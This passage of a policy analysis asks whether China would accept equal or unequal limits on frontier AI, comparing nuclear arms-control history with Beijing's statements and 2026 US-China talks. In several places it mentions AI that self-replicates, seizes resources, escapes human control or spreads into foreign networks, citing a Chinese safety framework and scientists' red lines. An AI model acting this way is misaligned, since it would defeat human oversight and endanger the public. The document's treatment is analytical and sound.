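The bargain Aschenbrenner has in mind began in 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace. The United States then supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose tasks included inspection, began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made the exchange a general rule. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other country that joined gave up nuclear weapons and kept a right to civilian nuclear technology.

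The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

However, most of the countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little to give up, because they had no serious weapons programme. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but they had American protection. Washington later pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which also depended on the United States for their defence, to abandon secret weapons work. China would be in a very different position, because the country asking it to give up frontier AI would be the one it most needs protection from. Many signatories also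 feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland, which had no plans to build a bomb, started the campaign for such a treaty at the United Nations in 1958.

No great-power rival of the United States ever gave up nuclear weapons under this bargain. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and kept its arsenal. In 1946, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it asked the Soviet Union to forgo the bomb and offered to disarm as well, but the Soviet Union refused. The nonproliferation system that succeeded came after that monopoly ended, and it relied on Soviet cooperation. A closer AI equivalent would have the United States and China agree on rules and then impose them together on everyone else, which is nearer to Tegmark's proposal than to Aschenbrenner's.

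Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the lessons for superintelligence, suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Galilei is unsure which lessons matter most, but this one fits the history, since the Baruch Plan failed and the more modest IAEA, created later, still operates.

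India showed how the exchange could go wrong. In the 1950s Canada supplied it with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate the treaty, and India denied breaking its promises to Canada and the United States. Canada ended its nuclear assistance, and the main supplier countries formed a group to tighten export rules.

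By then India had the plutonium and the trained engineers, and its suppliers could not take them back. Sharing AI benefits could fail in the same way if China used American systems for research that Washington considered forbidden and Beijing called civilian. The word "peaceful" in an agreement would settle little unless both governments had agreed in advance which uses it covered.

### How China answered

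China refused unequal nuclear restraint when it was weak and accepted formal obligations once it was one of the countries that kept their weapons. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical data. In a letter in June 1959, Moscow went back on the promise, partly because it was negotiating a test ban with the Americans. The Chinese named their first bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter. China's leaders therefore have experience of a stronger country withdrawing an offer of technology partly to suit a deal with someone else.

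In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests everywhere except underground. All three had already tested many weapons, while China had tested none. Beijing called the treaty a fraud that protected the great powers' nuclear monopoly, and proposed instead that every country destroy its nuclear weapons. Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about jointly stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, saying it did so to break the monopoly.

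In 1963 China was extremely poor and had just been through a terrible famine. It had quarrelled with the Soviet Union, and the United States did not recognise its government. If weakness and isolation were enough to make a government give up a decisive technology, China should have been a good candidate. But nobody offered it much for stopping, so the case does not show how it would have responded to a generous offer.

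Mao's public statements suggested little fear of the bomb. He called it a paper tiger and told a meeting in Moscow in 1957 that half of humanity would survive a nuclear war. He may have been hiding fear, because a leader without a bomb has good reason to sound unimpressed by it.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so it did not have to give up any weapons. In 1996 it signed a ban on all nuclear tests, after completing a final series of its own. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the ban.

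This history suggests that Beijing objects to limits that would stop it from catching up on essentials but can accept them once it has caught up. France, a democracy and an American ally, also rejected the 1963 treaty, built its own bomb and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, so the attitude may not be particularly Chinese or communist. In 1963 China was a revolutionary state outside the United Nations with almost no trade to lose, so its answer then is an uncertain guide to what today's government would accept.

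### SALT I and the effect of parity

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei uses as a model for a speed limit on AI, allow a clearer comparison because the same two governments discussed the same weapons at different stages of a race. In January 1964, when the United States was far ahead, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal because a freeze would have kept it behind, and then spent several years building missiles.

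In May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union were near nuclear parity, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had more launchers, while the United States had about twice as many warheads and more bombers, so each could tell its own generals that it had not come out behind. The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited missile defences and left both countries open to retaliation. Each side could check the other's compliance with satellites.

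*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on AI, cites SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on existential questions. The United States and the Soviet Union did cooperate, but neither had to give up its ability to destroy the other. The limits on launchers also left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, which they did.

A trailing power does not always need parity before it accepts limits. The Soviet Union was still well behind when it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments. The treaty set the same limits for both sides and let Moscow keep catching up through underground tests. Shared fear may therefore lead a trailing power to accept equal limits, especially if they allow it to keep catching up.

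The treaty limit on missile defences lasted 30 years. The United States withdrew in 2002, after giving the required notice, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Washington said it needed defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Whatever its motives, it left an agreement that Moscow valued when Moscow could do little about it. A Chinese negotiator could cite this as an example of the commitment problem.

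### Libya gives up its programme

Libya is the closest precedent for the two-step plan, in which a government that knows it is beaten accepts a deal. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya was under American sanctions, the United States had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in Iraq, and in October Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying parts for Gaddafi's uranium centrifuges. He wanted to end Libya's isolation and possibly to avoid Saddam's fate, but he had shown no particular fear of nuclear weapons.

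Washington and London largely kept their side of the deal at first. Inspectors removed the equipment, and the United States lifted most sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. In 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and NATO countries bombed his forces under a UN Security Council mandate to protect civilians. Rebels caught and killed him that October.

A ruler considering a deal like Libya's would notice that the governments that welcomed Gaddafi's disarmament later helped to overthrow him. Nobody had promised in 2003 to defend him against his own people, and the intervention had nothing to do with the weapons deal. His programme was also years away from a bomb, so he might have had none in 2011 even if he had kept it. Still, North Korea said in 2011 that the deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. China abstained on the Security Council resolution, which allowed it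 to pass, and later objected to how far NATO had gone.

Gaddafi's fall suggests that Beijing would ask whether Washington would keep Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference during a mass uprising, when American voters and allies might demand that Washington support it.

### Comparing the answers

| Trailing side | How far behind | The offer | Did it fear the weapon? | Answer | Did the bargain last? |
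|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946 | No bomb; three years from its first test | International control, with American disarmament at the end | Stalin apparently did not | Refused | It never began |
| Japan, 1922 | Smaller fleet and far smaller economy | Three-fifths of the American tonnage, American cuts, and limits on nearby bases | No, but it feared the cost and the American fleet | Accepted | Almost 15 years |
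| States without nuclear weapons, from 1968 | Most had no weapons programme | Civilian technology, and for some American protection | Many did | Most accepted | Yes, with a few breaches |
| India, 1950s to 1974 | No bomb | A reactor and supplies for peaceful use | It campaigned against nuclear tests | Took the help, later refused the treaty | No; it used the plutonium for a test |
| China, 1963 | No bomb; a year from its first test | A test ban, while others kept their weapons | Mao said not | Refused; joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as a nuclear power | It remains a member |
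| Soviet Union, 1972 | Near parity | Limits on both sides | Yes | Accepted | 30 years for missile defences |
| Libya, 2003 | No bomb; far weaker overall | An end to sanctions and isolation | No sign of it | Accepted | It stayed disarmed, but the government fell in 2011 |

Supporters of the two-step plan are right that a government can accept restraint without sharing the fear behind it. Japan and Libya both did so because competing would have left them worse off. The critic is wrong to assume, as a general rule, that a state gives up a weapon only if it values safety.

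The same table gives little reason to expect China to accept the deal that the plan needs. In none of its cases did a great power agree to abandon the most important military technology of its time while its main rival kept it. Japan was a great power but kept a strong fleet, and Libya, which gave up its whole weapons programme, was a small country that had not got far with it. The absence of a precedent doesn't make such a deal impossible, though. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the well-documented nuclear case is a single observation, and no American rival has ever been as far behind as Aschenbrenner imagines China would be.

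The trailing side's weakness at signing had little to do with how long a bargain lasted. Japan stayed in the Washington Naval Treaty while its leaders thought it served them, and left after people who hated its warship ratio took over. American allies have gone decades without nuclear weapons under American protection. The 1972 limits on US and Soviet arms held while each side could still retaliate. If China signed because it was losing, it would have no such protection. It would also be unable to retaliate if Aschenbrenner is right about what superintelligence could do to nuclear forces.

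### Where AI is different

AI could develop much faster than any of these weapons did. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States did. A battleship also took about four years to build, so Japan's two years' notice gave its rivals time to respond. Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China of just two years. If AI speeds up AI research, an agreement with a notice period of even six months could let a country leave legally and win before the others had restarted development.

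Secrecy is another difference between nuclear technology and AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments guarded nuclear technology closely in the 1940s, whereas private companies develop most AI and much of the knowledge is public. The early nuclear secrets were less well kept than many Americans believed. Groves himself supported an official account of how the bomb project had worked, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. But a bomb still required uranium and enormous factories, which gave inspectors more to look for than they would have when checking data centres for forbidden work. Inspecting data centres would also expose more of a country's commercial secrets.

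AI's commercial value makes it harder to give up than nuclear weapons. A country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but without frontier AI it might fall behind in every industry that uses the technology. AI's benefits are also harder to separate from its dangers. In 1946 American experts believed they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that other countries could use it to run power stations but not to make bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that they were wrong, and even Baruch cautioned that the public overestimated the method. A plan to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence depends on a similar separation, which nobody has yet shown how to achieve.

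Additional nuclear weapons also add little security once a country has enough to survive an attack and retaliate. China's small arsenal was enough for that. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more AI capability would similarly stop adding much security. If there is none, a trailing China could not stop at a modest level of capability and feel safe.

The chance that American AI escapes control gives Beijing a reason to want a mutual halt that Stalin did not have in 1946. Nuclear weapons carry no real equivalent of this risk because a bomb does not choose its own targets, so countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to worry about other governments' intentions and the occasional accident.

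The danger of AI escaping human control is also harder to recognise, because the case for it still rests partly on theory, while everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. Even so, Stalin responded to Hiroshima by speeding up his own programme. An AI disaster might frighten Beijing more, because the system would not have done what its makers wanted, whereas the bomb did. But if the disaster also revealed how powerful American AI had become, Beijing could react as Stalin did.

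## What Beijing's words and conduct suggest it would accept

How Beijing would react to an AI disaster depends partly on what it already believes about AI. Most of the published evidence is about whether the Chinese government takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. The two-step plan requires only that Beijing accept restraints that bind China more than the United States, which is a separate question, though the two are easily confused.

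Evidence that Beijing is concerned about AI's dangers does little to show whether it would accept the later deal, because a worried government could refuse to stop alone and an indifferent one could agree to if offered enough in return. Such evidence is more useful for judging whether Beijing would accept equal limits, since a government has little reason to want them unless it sees a danger that they would reduce.

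### Signs of concern

Chinese officials have said in writing that they fear losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, whose list of future risks includes AI that obtains resources by itself, makes copies of itself and tries to take control from humans. The committee gave loss of control more space in a second version a year later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China's standards administration and its internet regulator want AI monitored because it may go beyond human control. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

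Senior leaders speak more generally. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without working brakes. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for early-warning and emergency response systems. Xi's remarks are better evidence than Ding's, because Xi was instructing his own officials rather than reassuring foreign investors.

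Even so, translations can mislead. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When Xi asked at the same session for "controllable" AI hardware and software, he meant technology that foreigners could not cut off, rather than technology that its makers could keep under control.

China also signs international statements about AI. In 2023 it joined the United States and others in the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025 it signed the statement of the Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Paris statement had little to do with catastrophe, so a government could easily sign it without having thought about that risk, and the signatures don't show that Beijing was more worried than Washington.

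Some Chinese scientists have gone much further. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and drew up a list of "red lines". Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. One red line was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei would like the two governments to agree on, and it would bind both countries equally. But the scientists who attend these dialogues are mostly people who already worry about AI, and none of them could commit the Chinese government to anything.

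China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes, and much of its early work was representing China abroad, whereas the British institute has its own staff, who test unreleased models. The association gives foreign governments someone to talk to, but it isn't evidence that anyone in Beijing is checking Chinese models for dangerous abilities.

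### What the labs disclose

Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety evaluation results by 2025, which suggests much less concern, at least among the companies. Anthropic competes with these labs, so its figure needs checking against a source with different interests.

The Future of Life Institute opposes the race that Anthropic is in, which makes it a suitable check on Anthropic's count. In July 2025 it graded seven AI companies on safety, and both Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and two other American companies got a D. The institute cautioned that it was grading disclosure and self-regulation, which are less customary in China because companies there rely more on the state to set the rules. Its grades do not confirm Anthropic's exact count, but they are consistent with Anthropic's claim that Chinese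 labs disclosed little.

Chinese labs also test more than they publish. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a separate set, at least 95% of which the model should refuse to answer. But the standard mainly covers forbidden politics, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, so the tests show little about whether a model could help build a weapon or evade its makers' control.

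The count is therefore probably fair as a measure of what outsiders can learn about extreme risks, but too harsh as evidence that Chinese labs don't test their models. It is also getting old, since DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, although it had released the model for anyone to download eight months earlier.

The registration system shows that Beijing can hold up a product when it cares about the risk. Beijing has not publicly reported doing so over a possible loss of control over AI. This fits Chan's view that Chinese officials think the danger is still remote, but it would also fit if officials do not care about it.

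### Whether China is trying to reach the frontier

China's plans suggest that it is not racing to human-level AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and sets no date for AGI. Xi also emphasised applications in his April 2025 remarks. In January 2026 Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200 chips, which it would hardly have done if it expected the race to end within a few years.

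On this view, China follows closely because following is cheaper. Its labs learn from American models and release good alternatives at a lower price. China Daily's defence of Chinese AI fits this aim because it doesn't depend on Chinese models being the best in the world. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the newspaper pointed to DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which perform well enough at a much lower cost.

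Plenty of evidence counts against this view. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

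Companies' ambitions are not necessarily the government's, and chief executives have investors to impress. But Beijing knows what these companies want and has not told them to stop. China's position just behind the frontier doesn't show whether it chose to be there, since a country that wanted to lead but lacked chips would be in much the same position. Beijing's response to a large new supply of computing power would be more informative, but only if the supply didn't make China depend on the United States, because Beijing may have refused the H200 to avoid that dependence.

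If China really doesn't want to lead, it would be more willing to accept the later deal. In the earlier model of Beijing's choice, a government that was indifferent to catastrophe and valued winning at 100 would sign if its chance of winning was 20% or less. If it valued winning at only 50 and everything else stayed the same, it would sign with a chance of up to 40%.

If China is content to follow, the United States would have less reason to race, because Americans who want to race say that China will otherwise get to superintelligence first. An American slowdown would also slow a follower that depends partly on American models. Some danger would remain, because a follower six months behind could still build a dangerous system six months later, and it might try to take the lead if the leader stopped. That is a reason to negotiate limits on what both countries build, rather than to spend years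 gaining a lead that China wouldn't be contesting.

China might also refuse to sign away the option of leading in AI, even if it has no present plan to use it. If China follows today, it can still try to lead in ten years. A permanent ban would remove that option, and Beijing would have to explain to its own people why only Americans could be trusted with it.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

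The clearest restraint on AI that the two governments have agreed on is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed this in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments published the commitment. American officials needed more than a year of talks to get it.

The commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons treated the United States and China equally and seems to have required neither to change its plans. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, and nobody had shown that China planned to let a computer decide whether to launch its missiles. The commitment included no inspections or penalties.

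It took so long partly because Beijing links arms control to other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan, which suggests that an AI agreement could also fail over a dispute unrelated to AI. In September it declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. Both refusals came within a few months of the Lima statement, so they don't show that Beijing opposed human control.

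The delay is worrying for anyone who wants to wait for a crisis before negotiating. At the faster of the two rates of progress considered earlier, the length of the tasks AI can do could grow eightfold during a year of talks. The United States and China spent more than a year on one sentence that neither had much reason to oppose. An agreement with limits and inspectors would presumably take longer, unless both leaders were frightened enough to hurry.

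### China's reaction to pacing

Amodei, an American, called for a slowdown in an essay in September 2026. Chinese state media and officials attacked the essay within two days, mostly for what it proposed to do to China.

In an editorial reported by Reuters, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper claimed that the essay's true aim was to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of global rule-making. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" China's AI development to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. So at least one Chinese newspaper close to the Party has noticed the sequence that worries critics of the American plans, and it regards the offer of talks as part of the attack.

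The editorial objected to three of Amodei's measures: chip and equipment controls, action against distillation, and better security against theft of model weights. The objection to security is odd, because a lab that guards its own model takes nothing from China. Either Global Times was attacking everything in the essay, or it saw any measure that widened the gap as hostile. If Beijing takes the second view, even precautions that make American AI safer would be hard to present as harmless.

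Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Party's main newspaper, often writes more aggressively than Chinese diplomats speak, but this time the diplomats were also harsh. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Chinese expert called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless".

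Yet the quoted passages do not reject a slowdown that applies to both countries. Global Times argued for including China on the grounds that excluding it would make loss of control more likely. China Daily complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global, but said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. It also welcomed the AI safety talks they were planning.

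This is still far from accepting a limit on how fast China develops AI. Newspapers can call for China to be included in talks without knowing what their government would agree to. Distrust may also lead Beijing to reject even an offer that treats both sides equally. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. An official who believed them would suspect a trap if Washington proposed a pause, especially if it kept tightening chip controls.

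### The official dialogue of 2026

China and the United States held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they had held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, during a round of talks in the United States that also covered tariffs and investment. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that he wanted the two countries to continue the dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep AI under human control. He also said that they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other".

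Xi's last remark was probably aimed at export controls. If so, he was asking for help with China's AI development as well as cooperation on safety. Holding the talks within the trade negotiations also makes it easier for Chinese officials to ask for chips in return for any promise on safety.

After the meeting, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

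Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American aims in a speech before the November summit. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, he said the channel would let each government promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims and his warning that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

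A warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents spread into the other's networks and were mistaken for a deliberate attack. An exchange of testing methods might make Chinese models safer. But neither would stop anyone from training a more powerful model, so Beijing's participation in them is not evidence that it would accept limits, equal or unequal.

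### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

Bessent said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at others that it covered only major military actions. A rule limited to major actions would let an AI choose the targets of a small drone strike, which a rule covering every decision would forbid.

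Beijing's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control, but it contains no military pledge. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

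Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing published, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a promise about weapons. Either way, the Shenzhen agreement covers more than the 2024 statement, but the evidence for it is weaker because both governments published the 2024 commitment.

The leaders had little time for details. Their meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Taiwan, Iran and farm trade were also on the agenda. The American rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect the same day. China's foreign and commerce ministries had both opposed it, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, but Xi still met Trump and asked for coordination on AI. China made no visible concession in response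 to the rule.

The United States did not offer China a mutual limit either. In his remarks at the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle the technology, according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. In September, Bessent had rejected a pause on the grounds that the Chinese would not join one. Two months later Trump publicly rejected controls, so Bessent's claim about China was not tested.

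Xi may have been happy with an outcome that committed him to nothing. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a professor in Taiwan, who thinks Xi aimed to drag things out and keep talking. That would also fit the summit's meagre results on trade. A government might sound cooperative on safety and put off anything specific because it wanted time to build its own chips, or because it was sincerely worried but thought Trump had nothing to offer. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

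### Equal and unequal restraint

China's official position on who may develop AI dates from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The initiative says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Amodei's entente is almost exactly such a group. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

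An equal right to develop AI is compatible with an equal limit on developing it, but not with a permanent Chinese exit from the frontier while American companies carry on. This principle could also conflict with Tegmark's plan for the United States and China to jointly press every other country to follow their rules. Beijing has told poorer countries that it opposes that kind of monopoly, and it called the 1963 nuclear test ban a fraud for the same reason.

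The table sorts the evidence by the kind of restraint it suggests Beijing would accept.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Accepts equal restraint | It probably required no change from either country |
| Military AI agreement described by Bessent | Accepts equal restraint | Only the American government has described it |
| Chinese scientists' support for red lines | Some influential Chinese people want equal restraint | They do not speak for the government |
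| China Daily's call for cooperation | Open to equal restraint | It proposes no actual limit |
| "Equal rights", the attacks on Amodei and the protests against chip rules | Rejects unequal restraint | Governments often sound firm before they bargain |
| Registration of chatbots in China | Accepts limits on its own companies that the United States doesn't share | China chose them itself and can drop them |
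| Safety framework and safety association | Neither | They show concern, not a willingness to stop |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Neither | They exchange information without limiting development |

The registration rules are the closest Beijing has come to unequal restraint, since it accepted delays and costs for Chinese companies without waiting for Washington to do the same. The rules protect the Party's own control and leave frontier research alone. A supporter of the two-step plan could cite them as evidence that China doesn't insist on equality in everything, but Beijing may still refuse to limit its companies when a rival demands it.

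The evidence shows much more clearly what Beijing dislikes than what it would sign. Beijing has frequently and consistently objected to unequal limits in official statements, which matches its record on nuclear weapons, where it joined the main treaties only after it had its own arsenal. Its support for equal limits consists of general phrases and two narrow military commitments, one of them unconfirmed. Washington's best guess would be that Beijing is more likely to accept equal limits, but mainly because it seems so unlikely to accept unequal ones.

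### How much leaders' public words reveal

Chinese leaders have reasons both to exaggerate their concern about AI and to hide it. Exaggerating it makes them look responsible next to an American president who rejects regulation, and gives them an argument against export controls. But admitting they are frightened of AI would make it harder for them to bargain over the technology, and might alarm the public they are asking to adopt it.

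A statement that is easy to make is weak evidence of what a government believes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks Beijing is equally likely to be worried about AI or indifferent. A worried government would call for human control of AI 95% of the time, and an indifferent one 80% of the time, because the phrase sounds good and commits it to nothing. After hearing the phrase, the observer should put the chance that Beijing is worried at about 54%, up from 50%.

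Suppose Beijing held back a leading Chinese model for months because tests showed that it might escape control. If a worried government would do this 30% of the time and an indifferent one 5%, the observer should raise the estimate to about 86%. But this would show only that Beijing feared its own AI. To learn whether Beijing would accept limits that bind China more than the United States, someone would have to propose particular limits and see what Beijing asked for in return.

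The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could provide modest evidence of this kind. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials sent their American counterparts results that embarrass a Chinese lab, and not just the general principles they already state in speeches.
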